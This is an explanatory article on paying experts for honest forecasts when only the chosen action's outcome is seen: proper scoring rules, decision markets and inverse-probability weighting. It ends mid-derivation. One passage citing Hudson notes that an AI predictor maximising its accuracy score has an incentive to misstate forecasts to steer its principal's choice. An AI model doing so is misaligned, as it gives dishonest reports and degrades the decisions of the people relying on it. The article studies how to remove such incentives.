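# Rewarding honest probability reports when only the chosen action's outcome is observed

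## The setting: forecasts that decide what will be observed

People choosing between actions often ask better-informed people what each action would lead to. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, mentions a company's owners who want to know what the stock price will do if they drop the chief executive, and a patient who wants to know how long she will live under a particular treatment. Paying the advisers can give them a reason to answer carefully and truthfully. For ordinary forecasts, such as tomorrow's weather, statisticians worked out decades ago how the payment should depend on the forecast and the event. Payments for advice about a decision are harder to design because only the chosen action's outcome is observed, and the advice influences which action is chosen and therefore which forecasts can be checked. Decision and game theorists study when payments can still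 make honesty the advisers' best policy, and what the decision maker has to give up in exchange.

### The model

The principal chooses the action and pays for advice. The agents, whom many papers call experts, state probabilities. Each action either succeeds or fails. This is a Bernoulli outcome, written as x = 1 for success and x = 0 for failure.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy, where either investment ends in profit or loss. Suppose an agent thinks that solar has a 2/3 chance of turning a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. These two probabilities are the agent's belief, and the two it states to the company are its report. The agent can report any probabilities it likes, because the company cannot inspect its belief.

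The company first announces how it will use the agents' reports to choose an investment and how it will pay the agents. The agents then report a probability of profit for each investment. The company picks one, say solar, waits to see whether it makes money, and pays the agents according to their reports and the outcome. It never finds out whether wind would have made money.

The principal sees only the chosen option's outcome, which learning theorists call bandit feedback. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees only what his own machine pays out. The opposite is full information, which weather forecasters have because everyone sees whether it rained, whatever the forecast was. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) connects the two literatures. In its simulations, agents who earn money for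 accurate reports learn to solve a bandit problem in which some information about the situation arrives before each choice.

### Paying for a single forecast

We begin with one event that everybody will observe. Suppose the company has already committed to solar and only wants to know the chance of a profit. The agent believes this chance is p and reports q. A scoring rule is a function s(q, x) that maps the report q and the observed outcome x to a payment.

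The obvious payment rule of deducting the size of the error, so that the agent earns 1 − |x − q|, encourages an agent who thinks a profit is likely to report that it is certain. An agent who believes the probability of a profit is 2/3 expects to earn (2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q), which increases with q, so its best report is 1.

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the error instead. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) writes the Brier score as a loss, (x − q)²; as a reward it becomes 1 − (x − q)². An agent who honestly reports 2/3 now earns 8/9 if solar makes a profit and 5/9 if it makes a loss, and so expects 2/3 × 8/9 + 1/3 × 5/9 = 7/9, or about 0.778. By reporting 0.9 it would earn 0.99 on a profit but only 0.19 on a loss, which averages out at 0.723. For any belief and any report, the expected payment works out as

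1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The agent's report does not affect the first part. The last term is the penalty for lying, which equals the square of the difference between the probability the agent reports and the one it believes.

The other standard choice is the log score, which I. J. Good introduced in 1952. The agent earns log q after a success and log(1 − q) after a failure. Its expected score, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Hanson notes that no other rule can both reward a forecaster and evaluate its performance by standard statistical likelihood methods. But an agent who reports 0 and then sees a success scores minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues leave the log score out of their analysis.

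For an agent who believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of a profit, the expected payments compare as follows (with natural logarithms):

| Report | Absolute error | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | −0.693 |
| 2/3 (honest) | 0.556 | 0.778 | −0.637 |
| 0.9 | 0.633 | 0.723 | −0.838 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | −∞ |

The negative numbers under the log score are harmless because the principal can add a constant to every payment, or multiply them all by a positive factor, without changing which report is best. Hanson uses this freedom to meet the further condition that an honest agent should expect at least as much from taking part as from staying away.

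Economists call a payment scheme incentive compatible when honesty maximises the agent's expected payment. A scoring rule with this property is proper, and it is strictly proper if every other report gives the agent a lower expected payment. Chen and colleagues point out that a flat payment of $5 is proper but useless, because the agent earns the same whatever they report. Ruberry (2013), in *Prediction Markets*, makes the same point with a meteorologist who believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Unless the rule is strictly proper, the meteorologist might earn just as much, or more, by reporting 50%.

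### The tangent line

The Brier and log scores belong to one family. Every scoring rule for a Bernoulli outcome of the form

s(q, x) = G(q) + G′(q)(x − q)

is proper if G is a convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, and G′ is its slope. The proof takes a few lines. An agent with belief p expects x to be p on average, and for a fixed report the formula is a straight line in x, so the expected payment is G(q) + G′(q)(p − q). That is the height, at the point p, of the line that touches the graph of G at q. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangent lines, so the agent can never expect more than G(p), and it gets exactly G(p) by reporting q = p. If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, each tangent meets the curve at a single point and any dishonest report costs something.

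For the Brier reward, G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), which has value 0.91 and slope 0.8 at a report of 0.9. At the belief of 2/3, the tangent from that point has value 0.91 − 0.8 × 0.233 = 0.723, the figure in the table, while G itself is 0.778. For the log score, G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q). For the flat payment, G is the constant 5, so all the tangents coincide.

Every proper rule belongs to this family. Under any proper rule, the agent's expected payment for a fixed report q is a straight line in its belief p, running from s(q, 0) at p = 0 to s(q, 1) at p = 1. Let G(p) be the highest expected payment the agent can get at belief p by choosing among reports. G is convex because it is the maximum of a set of straight lines. Since the rule is proper, q is a best report at p = q, so the line for q touches G there and is a tangent. (Where G has a corner, several lines can touch it without rising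 above it, and any of their slopes will do for G′.) *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general result from McCarthy, who in 1956 covered events with finitely many outcomes, to Gneiting and Raftery, who completed the characterisation in 2007.

G(p) is the reward an honest agent with belief p expects, and it varies with p. Under the Brier reward, the agent expects 0.778 when its belief is 2/3, 0.76 when it is 2/5, 0.75 when it is 1/2, and 1 when the agent is certain. A weather forecaster can't exploit this variation, because the forecast doesn't affect which question is scored. An agent who advises on a choice may be able to, because its advice can affect which action is taken and therefore which forecast is scored.

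### From reports to a choice

Before the company decides, it announces a decision rule, a function from reports to the probability of choosing each action. The most natural one is the max rule, under which the principal always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. Given reports of 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, the company builds solar. The principal could instead take the leading action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Unlike the max rule, this rule has full support, which means that every action has a positive chance of being chosen whatever the agents report. The best-known repair, random choice with reweighted scores, depends on full support.

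The payment now comes from a decision scoring rule, a scoring rule for reports that influence which action the principal takes. Chen and colleagues let the payment depend on the action, on the outcome, on the report and on the probabilities with which the principal made its choice. With one agent and two actions, the agent's expected payment is

(chance of solar) × (expected score if solar) + (chance of wind) × (expected score if wind).

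In the single-event case, the report affected the expected payoff only through the score. Here it also affects the chance that each action is chosen, because the decision rule computes those chances from the report. The tangent argument applies to each action's expected score, but not to the chances that weight those scores. Whether honesty maximizes the overall expected score therefore depends on both the decision rule and the scoring rule, and a strictly proper scoring rule alone does not guarantee that it will.

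### Several agents

A principal who consults several agents under an ordinary scoring rule gets a separate forecast from each. Hanson surveys the work on merging such forecasts into one distribution and finds it mostly discouraging, because some quite mild requirements on the merging procedure conflict. His alternative is the market scoring rule, in which agents take turns revising a single public forecast. Each agent earns the change in score that its revision caused, s(new forecast, x) − s(old forecast, x).

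Suppose the public forecast for solar is 1/2 and an agent who believes 2/3 moves it to 2/3. Under the Brier reward, this agent earns 8/9 − 3/4, about 0.139, if solar makes a profit, and loses about 0.194 if it does not. Its expected gain is 1/36, the square of the distance between its belief and the old forecast. The agent cannot affect the old forecast's score, so subtracting it does not change the best report, and an agent who agrees with the public forecast cannot expect to gain by moving it. Since agents can lose money, Hanson would have them deposit enough in advance to cover the worst case. Each agent in effect pays off the one before, so the principal pays only the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. Starting from 1/2, that difference cannot exceed 1/4 however many agents take part.

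This argument covers one revision at a time. An agent who can revise more than once may do better by misleading the others and then collecting the reward for correcting them. Results for market scoring rules therefore usually assume a myopic agent, which maximises the payment for its current report and ignores later effects.

In a decision market, agents take turns revising a public set of forecasts, one for each action, and the principal applies the decision rule to the final set. The last agent sets those final forecasts, while an earlier agent affects the choice only through what later agents do with its revision.

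### What the model takes for granted

The results depend heavily on three assumptions. First, agents are risk-neutral, so they care about the average payment and not its spread. Hanson mentions the old remedy of paying risk-averse agents in lottery tickets. Second, agents are indifferent to which action the principal takes, except as it affects their payment. A consultant with shares in a turbine maker would violate this assumption. Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Craig Boutilier in which the agent prefers some actions and the principal compensates it for losing them, but in that model the action doesn't affect the event the agent predicts. Third, agents already hold their information at the start and spend nothing to get it. They also know the decision rule and the payment rule before they report, and they can influence the outcome only through the principal's choice.

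This problem differs from two related ones. In much of economics, a principal–agent problem concerns hidden effort. An employee may work or shirk, the employer sees only the result, and wages have to make work worthwhile. The agents here do no work on the project, and the principal carries out the action itself. In 1989 Kent Osband studied the related question of paying agents to go and learn something, which Chen and colleagues set aside. The second problem is persuading users to explore, in which a platform wants visitors to try unfamiliar options so that later visitors benefit from what they find. The platform holds the information in that problem and its users choose, whereas here the principal chooses and the agents hold the information.

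### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson dates the idea of decision markets to 25 April 1996 in his essay *My Best Idea* (2026). His *Policy Markets*, a web page of that date, describes bets on whether the United States will go to war that are cancelled if Bill Clinton loses the election. The price of these bets estimates the chance of war if Clinton wins. The price of a matching set of bets, cancelled if he wins, estimates the chance of war if he loses, and a voter can compare the two. Hanson developed the scheme in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets", and, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, soon called its use in government futarchy.

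Under the 1999 proposal, the energy company would run one strictly proper market for solar and another for wind. If the company builds solar, it scores the solar forecasts in the usual way and voids the wind market, so nobody gains or loses on wind. Each market alone has the incentives described above, but Hanson did not analyse whether the two together keep them. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm did so in 2010, in the first formal treatment of the question, and found that an agent can profit by misreporting.

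## Why scoring only the chosen action invites misreporting

In the simplest case, one agent reports once. The principal chooses an action by the max rule and observes its outcome. It then pays the agent a strictly proper score on the forecast for that action and nothing for the other forecast.

### Talking down the better action

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the agent believes that action 1 has a 0.5 chance of success and action 2 a 0.25 chance. The principal pays the log score, plus 1 to keep the numbers positive. If the agent reports honestly, the principal takes action 1 and the agent expects

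1 + 0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 ≈ 0.70,

with logarithms to base 10. Now suppose the agent reports 0.2 for action 1 and keeps its honest 0.25 for action 2. The principal takes action 2, and the agent expects

1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

Natural logarithms give 0.307 for honesty and 0.438 for the lie, and the Brier reward gives 0.75 and 0.8125. Under each of these scores, the agent gets a higher reward by lying, even though the lie halves the principal's chance of success.

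The log score still works as intended on the only forecast it scores, since the agent reports exactly what it believes about action 2. The agent lies about action 1, but the principal never tries that action, so the lie doesn't lower the agent's score and no later evidence can expose it. If action 2 fails, the agent can point out that it forecast a probable failure.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes this as steering the principal to the action with the lower variance. This is exactly true under the Brier reward, because an honest agent's expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance of a Bernoulli outcome with success probability p. Hudson is writing about AI systems, particularly the proposal to use highly capable ones only for making predictions. A published prediction can change the event it is about. One workaround is to ask the system what would happen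 under each action the principal might take, but a system that maximises its accuracy score then has an incentive to influence which action the principal takes.

### Why no payment makes the whole report honest

Othman and Sandholm's first theorem shows that under a deterministic decision rule, one that never randomises, no payment makes honesty about every action strictly best for the agent. This holds even if the payment depends on everything the agent reported, not only on the forecast for the chosen action.

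Suppose one agent has the beliefs (0.5, 0.25) and another has the beliefs (0.5, 0.4). Both think that action 1 has a 0.5 chance of success, and under the max rule, either honest report leads the principal to take action 1. Let V be the expected payment for reporting (0.5, 0.25), and W the expected payment for reporting (0.5, 0.4). Both agents calculate the same V and W, because they differ only about action 2, which neither report would lead the principal to take. Honesty is strictly best for the first agent only if V > W, and for the second only if W > V, so it can't be strictly best for both.

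The proof needs two different reports that lead to the same action and agree about that action. Every deterministic rule has such a pair. For the case of two actions, suppose a rule had none. When the reported probability for action 1 is 0.3, the rule can choose action 1 for at most one reported probability for action 2, since two would make a pair. The same is true when the reported probability for action 1 is 0.6. If the reported probability for action 2 is neither of these two exceptions, the rule must choose action 2 whether the reported probability for action 1 is 0.3 or 0.6. Those two reports agree about action 2, so they form a pair, which contradicts the assumption.

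The theorem can still apply when the choice is partly random. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extend it to any rule under which two reports lead to the same selection probabilities and differ only in their forecasts for actions with no chance of selection. Suppose a company has three projects, drops the one with the lowest forecast and tosses a coin between the other two. An agent with beliefs (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) and an agent with beliefs (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) face the same coin toss and the same expected payments, so the same contradiction follows. Chen and Kash left open what happens under other rules that give some action no chance after some reports. Chen and colleagues later showed that, with a single agent and a strictly proper payment, the rule may exclude an action after certain reports, but arbitrarily close to each of them is another report after which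 every action has some chance.

### Settling for honesty about the chosen action

A principal wants to find the best action and know its chance of success, so it may not care whether the agent is honest about actions the principal rightly rejects. Othman and Sandholm therefore set a lower standard, calling a payment quasi-strictly proper if it gives the agent a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen action and no incentive to lie about the others.

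Ties make this harder to define. Suppose the agent believes that each action has a 0.5 chance and reports 0.4 for action 1. The principal takes action 2, and the agent has lost nothing by lying, because the two actions were equally good. Chen and Kash point out that this counts as a failure under Othman and Sandholm's wording, even for a payment that Othman and Sandholm had offered as a success. Chen and Kash's amended definition requires a strict penalty only for lies about actions that the principal might take after hearing the report.

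Even this standard is out of reach under the max rule if the score is symmetric. A symmetric score treats success and failure alike, so that a report of q followed by a success earns as much as a report of 1 − q followed by a failure:

s(q, 1) = s(1 − q, 0).

The Brier and log scores both have this property. As before, let G(p) be what an honest agent with belief p expects once the principal has chosen the action. Then

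G(p) = p s(p, 1) + (1 − p) s(p, 0) = p s(1 − p, 0) + (1 − p) s(1 − p, 1) = G(1 − p).

An honest agent therefore expects the same score from an action that succeeds 80% of the time as from one that succeeds 20% of the time.

Under the max rule, making honesty a best policy also requires that G never fall as p rises. Suppose the agent believes that action 1 has chance p₁ and action 2 a smaller chance p₂. An honest agent gets G(p₁), but it could get G(p₂) by understating action 1 enough that action 2 is chosen and reporting p₂ truthfully. If G(p₂) were larger than G(p₁), the agent would do better to misreport. But G(0.2) = G(0.8), so a G that never falls must be flat from 0.2 to 0.8. The same holds for every pair p and 1 − p, so G is flat everywhere. By the tangent argument, a flat G gives the agent no strict incentive to be honest, even about the chosen action.

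Making the payment depend on the agent's other forecasts would not help. Chen and Kash prove that under any proper payment, the agent's expected score cannot depend on its reports about actions the rule will not take.

The argument doesn't rule out scores that favour success over failure, and Othman and Sandholm found one that works under the max rule. Hudson explains that a principal might still want a symmetric score because, with many possible outcomes, a score that favours the good ones requires the principal to specify how much it values each of them, which can be very difficult.

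### How often the agent steers, and how badly

A symmetric, strictly convex G is lowest at 1/2, so the agent wants the principal to take the action whose chance of success is furthest from 1/2. With two actions, that is the worse action exactly when the two chances add up to less than 1. An agent who believes 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind has no reason to lie, because these add up to more than 1. If it believed 1/4 for wind instead, its expected Brier reward would be 0.8125 for wind and 0.778 for solar, and it would understate solar's chance to make the principal choose wind.

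With more than two actions, the action whose probability is furthest from 1/2 is either the best or the worst. If the agent's beliefs were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that action would be the worst half the time, however many actions there were.

The agent can also gain very little from misreporting while the principal loses a lot. Suppose one action has a 98% chance of success and the other a 1% chance. The Brier reward gives an honest agent 0.9804 in expectation for the good action and 0.9901 for the bad one. The agent would therefore steer the principal to the bad action to gain 0.0097, cutting the chance of success from 98% to 1%.

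An agent can gain much more from recommending a bad action when there are more possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an agent who recommends an action and receives a Brier score on its forecast for that action. The best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another leads to one bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast has an expected score of 1/m for the best action and a score of 1 for the bad one. With ten outcomes, the agent can expect to score ten times as much by recommending the bad action.

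Symmetric strictly proper scoring rules give an honest agent a higher expected score when the outcome distribution is more extreme. Hudson writes that this is true of all strictly proper rules, but a rule that favours success can give an honest agent its lowest expected score when success is impossible, which avoids this problem.

Chen and Kash mention, as a strange example, a decision rule that takes the action whose reported probability is furthest from 0.5. The payment they derive for this rule is quasi-strictly proper and equals the Brier reward minus a constant. The Brier score, an ordinary accuracy score, is therefore exactly right for a principal who wants the most predictable action, but most principals want the most successful one.

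### A correction to sell

Hanson's decision markets, which void all bets on the rejected actions, give traders a different reason to lie. Chen and colleagues show this with their energy company. The public forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last agent to trade agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company will apply the max rule to this agent's final forecasts.

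If the agent is honest, it lowers the solar forecast to 1/3 and leaves the wind forecast unchanged. The company then builds wind and voids the solar market, so the agent earns nothing for its correction, even though the information was valuable to the company. The agent also earns nothing on wind, because it didn't change that forecast.

Suppose it instead lowers solar to 1/3 and also declares that wind has no chance at all. The company now builds solar. Chen and colleagues use a quadratic score equal to 1 − 2(x − q)², which has twice the penalty of the Brier reward. The payments on solar are then:

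| Result | Score of the old forecast (2/3) | Score of the new forecast (1/3) | Agent's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 7/9 | 1/9 | −2/3 |
| Loss | 1/9 | 7/9 | +2/3 |

The agent thinks a loss is twice as likely as a profit, so its expected reward is 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Under the Brier reward, it would be 1/9. By the agent's own estimate, the company's chance of a profit has dropped from 2/5 to 1/3.

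Any wind forecast below 1/3, not just zero, would have earned the agent the same 2/9, because the company voids the wind market. The agent could also have left wind alone and lowered solar only to 0.41, just high enough to keep solar ahead. Its expected reward would then have been about 0.21, most of the reward for the full correction, and no single forecast would have looked absurd.

The manipulation can also occur when the options are not both poor. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who is hiring one of two software developers and wants the project finished on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An agent believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%, so it can improve only A's forecast. If it reports honestly, the manager still hires B and the agent earns nothing. By pushing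 B's forecast below 70%, the agent gets A hired and is paid for raising A's forecast from 60% to 70%.

That correction raises the agent's Brier reward by 0.01. To get this increase, the agent lowers the manager's chance of finishing on time by ten percentage points.

### Two temptations, one formula

A sole agent wants the principal to take an action that is easy to predict. An agent in a market wants it to take an action whose public forecast is wrong, so that there is a correction to sell. The Brier reward shows how these temptations are related. A sole agent who is honest about the chosen action expects

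3/4 + (p − 1/2)²,

which is another way of writing 1 − p(1 − p). An agent in a market who moves the public forecast from r to its honest belief expects (p − r)². In both cases the payment grows with the distance between the agent's belief and a benchmark. For the sole agent the benchmark is 1/2 whatever the action, and in the market it is the forecast that other agents have left.

The table gives the expected Brier payments for the three examples, with the better action first in each pair. The payments for the 0.5 and 0.25 example apply when the public forecast already matches the agent's beliefs.

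| Agent's beliefs | Sole agent expects | Public forecasts | Agent in a market expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: 0.5; action 2: 0.25 | 0.750; 0.813 | 0.5; 0.25 | 0; 0 |
| Wind: 2/5; solar: 1/3 | 0.760; 0.778 | 2/5; 2/3 | 0; 0.111 |
| Developer B: 0.8; developer A: 0.7 | 0.840; 0.790 | 0.8; 0.6 | 0; 0.010 |

The energy company would get bad advice from either a sole agent or an agent in a market. The manager would get honest advice from a sole agent, who earns more if the manager hires B, but dishonest advice from the same agent in a market. In the 0.5 and 0.25 example, the sole agent lies, while the agent in a market would gain nothing by lying. A payment that removes the incentive to favour predictable actions may therefore leave the incentive to favour mispriced ones. Othman and Sandholm's result for markets is more negative than their result for a sole agent. Under the max rule, even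 a score that favours success does not make honesty the last trader's best policy.

### When the principal sees every outcome

Both temptations disappear if the principal can observe what every action would have led to and scores all the forecasts. The agent's expected Brier payment is then the sum of G(p) − (q − p)² over all actions. The report may still affect which action the principal takes, but the sum includes every action's term regardless, so the agent does best by reporting every forecast honestly.

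In the 0.5 and 0.25 example, an honest agent would expect a total score of 0.75 + 0.8125 = 1.5625 whichever action the principal took. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 would lower its expected score by 0.3² = 0.09 and bring no benefit. In the energy market, an honest agent would expect to gain 0.111 for correcting the solar forecast even though the company went on to build wind. Declaring wind hopeless would now reduce the agent's expected score by (2/5)² = 0.16, which is more than the 0.111 gained from the correction.

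In some real decisions, the outcome of the rejected option can still be observed. An investor who buys one of two listed shares can look up the price of the other a year later, and so can pay an adviser for the accuracy of both forecasts. The energy company cannot do this because it sees only the outcome of the action it chooses. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which designs payments for advice in ordinary language, makes the same distinction. It scores advice against an outcome that the advice does not affect, and notes that this is impossible when the principal always follows the advice and sees only the result.

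A principal who can see only one outcome could also choose an action before hearing any reports. The agent would then have no reason to steer the choice, but the principal would have no use for the advice. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) finds that when the principal is free to pick any decision rule, the rule that serves it best removes the agent's incentive to be honest.

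## Random choice with scores divided by the chance of selection

A principal who sees only the chosen action's outcome can choose partly at random to give an agent the same incentives as if the principal saw every action's outcome. The principal gives every action a positive probability, draws one, and pays the agent the score on that action's forecast divided by that action's probability. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

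Othman and Sandholm left open how to pay agents when the choice is random. Chen and Kash solved the problem for a single agent in 2011, but warned that randomness alone would not fix the incentives in a market, and asked whether any random rule could. Later that year, Chen and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that every rule with full support, meaning that every action has a positive chance of selection, can fix them if the principal divides the scores by the chosen action's chance of selection.

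### How the probabilities cancel

Suppose there are two actions. The agent believes that they succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and reports q₁ and q₂. The principal takes action 1 with probability d₁ and action 2 with probability d₂. Both are positive and they add up to 1, and both may depend on the report. Let s be any strictly proper scoring rule. If the principal takes action 1 and observes x, it pays s(q₁, x)/d₁. The agent's expected payment is then

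d₁ [p₁ s(q₁, 1)/d₁ + (1 − p₁) s(q₁, 0)/d₁] + d₂ [p₂ s(q₂, 1)/d₂ + (1 − p₂) s(q₂, 0)/d₂].

Inside the first bracket every term carries a 1/d₁, which the d₁ in front removes. The same happens with d₂, and what remains is

[p₁ s(q₁, 1) + (1 − p₁) s(q₁, 0)] + [p₂ s(q₂, 1) + (1 − p₂) s(q₂, 0)].

This is what the agent would expect if the principal could see both outcomes and paid both scores in full. The selection probabilities cancel, so although the agent can change them by changing its report, doing so doesn't affect its expected payment. The forecast q₁ appears only in the first bracket, so the agent does best by setting it to p₁, and likewise with q₂ and p₂. The same steps work for any number of actions and for more than two outcomes.

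If the principal takes an action only a tenth of the time, the agent receives a score for it just that often, but each score is multiplied by ten.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the agent believes that action 1 has a 0.6 chance of success and action 2 a 0.5 chance, and the principal pays the Brier reward, 1 − (x − q)². An honest agent scores 0.84 if action 1 succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, which averages 0.76. On action 2 it scores 0.75 either way. The table shows what the principal pays after dividing each score by the chance of selecting that action, for three probabilities of taking action 1.

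| Probability of action 1 | Paid if action 1 succeeds | Paid if action 1 fails | Paid if the principal takes action 2 | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.28 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 7.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 75.00 | 1.51 |

The expected payment is always 0.76 + 0.75 = 1.51, but the payment for the unlikely action grows without limit as its chance of being selected shrinks. Because only the average is fixed, the argument holds only if agents are risk-neutral. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a risk-averse agent may move its report toward 1/2 even under an ordinary quadratic score, because a report of 1/2 earns the same amount whatever happens.

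Suppose the principal takes the leading action with probability 0.9, and the agent understates action 1 as 0.4 to put action 2 in the lead. With probability 0.9 the principal takes action 2 and pays 0.75/0.9, or 0.833. With probability 0.1 it takes action 1, where the false forecast has an expected score of 0.72, and pays 0.72/0.1, or 7.2, on average. The agent's expected payment is therefore 0.75 + 0.72 = 1.47. This is 0.04 less than it would expect from an honest report, because the misstatement lowers the expected score for action 1 by the square of its size and changing the leading action gains the agent nothing.

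Without the division, an agent can still gain by lying. Take Othman and Sandholm's agent, who believes 0.5 and 0.25 and would like to report 0.2 for the better action. If the principal randomises in the same way but pays the plain Brier reward, the agent expects 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.8125, about 0.756, from reporting honestly and 0.9 × 0.8125 + 0.1 × 0.66, about 0.797, from lying. The 10% chance of being caught is too small to deter the lie. With the division, the agent expects 1.5625 from honesty and 1.4725 from lying, the same as under full information.

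### The grader who marks one question

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each student's midterm. If the assistant picks some questions more often than others, students will study for those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being picked and dividing the mark on the picked question by its chance.

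Suppose a student's two answers deserve 8 and 5 marks out of 10, and the assistant picks the first question with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise. The student receives 8/0.8 = 10 marks if the assistant picks the first question and 5/0.2 = 25 marks if the assistant picks the second. The 25 is above the 10-mark maximum, but the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13, the total the student would get if the assistant read both answers. One more deserved mark on either question raises the expected grade by one, so the student has no reason to favour the question that the assistant is more likely to pick.

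The grade is an unbiased estimate of the full total, meaning that it is right on average. A principal who weights scores this way likewise pays an unbiased estimate of what it would have paid if it had seen every outcome.

### Setting the probabilities after reading the reports

So far the principal has had to announce its decision rule before the agents report. Chen and colleagues can drop this requirement because the selection probabilities cancel. An agent only needs to believe that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the principal will divide the score by the chosen action's actual probability of selection.

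The principal can therefore read the reports before setting the probabilities. It might take the leader with probability 0.99 if the gap is wide and 0.6 if the forecasts nearly tie, and an honest agent in the example above would expect 1.51 in both cases. But the principal has to act on the result of the draw. If the agents suspect that it will take the leader regardless, they have the same incentives to misreport as under the max rule. A company may find it hard to convince anyone that it would build the worse plant if the draw selected it.

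### Why every action needs a chance

In a market, no other payment can make honesty strictly best while the principal rules out actions that look hopeless. The proof uses what Chen and colleagues call a strictly proper pair of a decision rule and a decision scoring rule. In such a pair, the expected score of a forecast does not depend on the probabilities with which the principal chooses, and only the honest forecast maximises it. The definition allows one agent's forecasts to earn the score while another's determine the choice, as happens in a market when somebody else trades last.

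Suppose that after some set of final forecasts, the energy company has no chance of building wind. Two agents traded earlier, and the final forecasts are the same whatever they report. Both believe that solar has a 2/3 chance of a profit, but one believes wind has a 2/5 chance and the other 1/4. Both agents expect the same payment for any given report, because the company will build solar and they agree about solar. So any report that is best for one is also best for the other. In a strictly proper pair, an agent's only best report is its own belief. These two agents have different beliefs, so the pair cannot be strictly proper.

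This contradiction arises if there is even one set of final forecasts under which some action has no chance of being chosen. The earlier impossibility proof for a sole agent needed two reports that led to the same choice, because there the agent's own report determined the choice.

Conversely, if a decision rule has full support, dividing the score by the selection probability gives a payment that makes the pair strictly proper. A decision rule can therefore belong to a strictly proper pair if and only if it has full support. The theorem sets no lower limit on the probabilities, so the principal can take its favourite action with a probability as close to 1 as it likes, but not exactly 1.

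### The whole family of payments

Dividing an ordinary score is one way to build a strictly proper pair. Chen and colleagues also describe all the others, and their result extends the tangent-line formula for a single event. Let G(q₁, q₂) be a strictly convex function of both forecasts, and let g₁ and g₂ be its slopes as q₁ or q₂ alone changes. For Bernoulli outcomes, if the principal takes action a and observes x, it can pay

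G(q₁, q₂) + gₐ (x − qₐ)/dₐ.

Averaging over the choice and the outcome cancels the probabilities again and gives

G(q₁, q₂) + g₁ (p₁ − q₁) + g₂ (p₂ − q₂).

With two forecasts, the graph of G is a bowl-shaped surface, so the tangent line from the one-event case becomes a tangent plane. The plane touches the surface at the agent's report, and the expression is the plane's height at the agent's true belief. The surface lies above the plane everywhere except at the report, so the agent expects G(p₁, p₂) if it reports honestly and less if it doesn't.

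Conversely, every strictly proper pair has a rule with full support and a payment of this form, apart from an extra amount that does not depend on the outcome and averages to zero over the random draw. G must be convex for the same reason as with one event, except that planes replace straight lines.

Frongillo and Kash (2012) show in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that the same reasoning covers auctions, ordinary scoring rules and several other problems. It applies whenever the expected reward for a fixed report is a linear function of the agent's private information, plus a constant. They include Chen and Kash's single-agent theorem among the results that could have been derived from their general theorem.

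The formula lets the principal change how widely payments spread without changing the expected payment for any belief or report. In the example with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.5, weighting the Brier reward corresponds to a G that adds the two Brier curves, so G is 1.51, with slopes 0.2 and 0. If the principal takes action 1 with probability 0.9, the formula pays 1.60 when action 1 succeeds, 1.38 when it fails and 1.51 when the principal takes action 2. The simple weighted score has the same expected payment but paid 7.50 in that last case. The formula's payments spread less because it divides only the part of the score that depends on the outcome by the chance of selection. It can still produce large payments. If the forecast for an action with a 0.1 chance of selection is 0.25, a success on that action lowers the agent's payment by 3.75.

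G can also include terms that combine different actions' probabilities, as in G = q₁² − q₁q₂ + q₂², instead of being a sum of separate curves, one for each action. If the agent misstates the two probabilities by e₁ and e₂, its expected payment falls by e₁² − e₁e₂ + e₂². Overstating both by 0.1 lowers it by 0.01, while overstating one and understating the other by 0.1 lowers it by 0.03. This payment penalizes errors about the gap between the actions more than errors about their general level, which would suit a principal who mainly wants to know which action is better.

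### The narrow exception for a sole agent

Honest reporting requires full support in markets, but there are exceptions when a sole agent's report determines the choice. Later papers tend to omit this qualification. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) says that honesty returns exactly when the principal commits to full support and inverse-probability corrections, and *Beyond Self-Resolution* also lists full support as a requirement.

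Chen and Kash give one. Let the principal choose each action with a probability proportional to its forecast, so that forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 give probabilities of 6/11 and 5/11. An action with a forecast of zero has no chance if the other forecast is positive, so this rule lacks full support. After a success the principal pays 2(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂², and after a failure −q₁² − q₂². The agent believes that the chosen action will succeed with probability (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂)/(q₁ + q₂), and therefore expects

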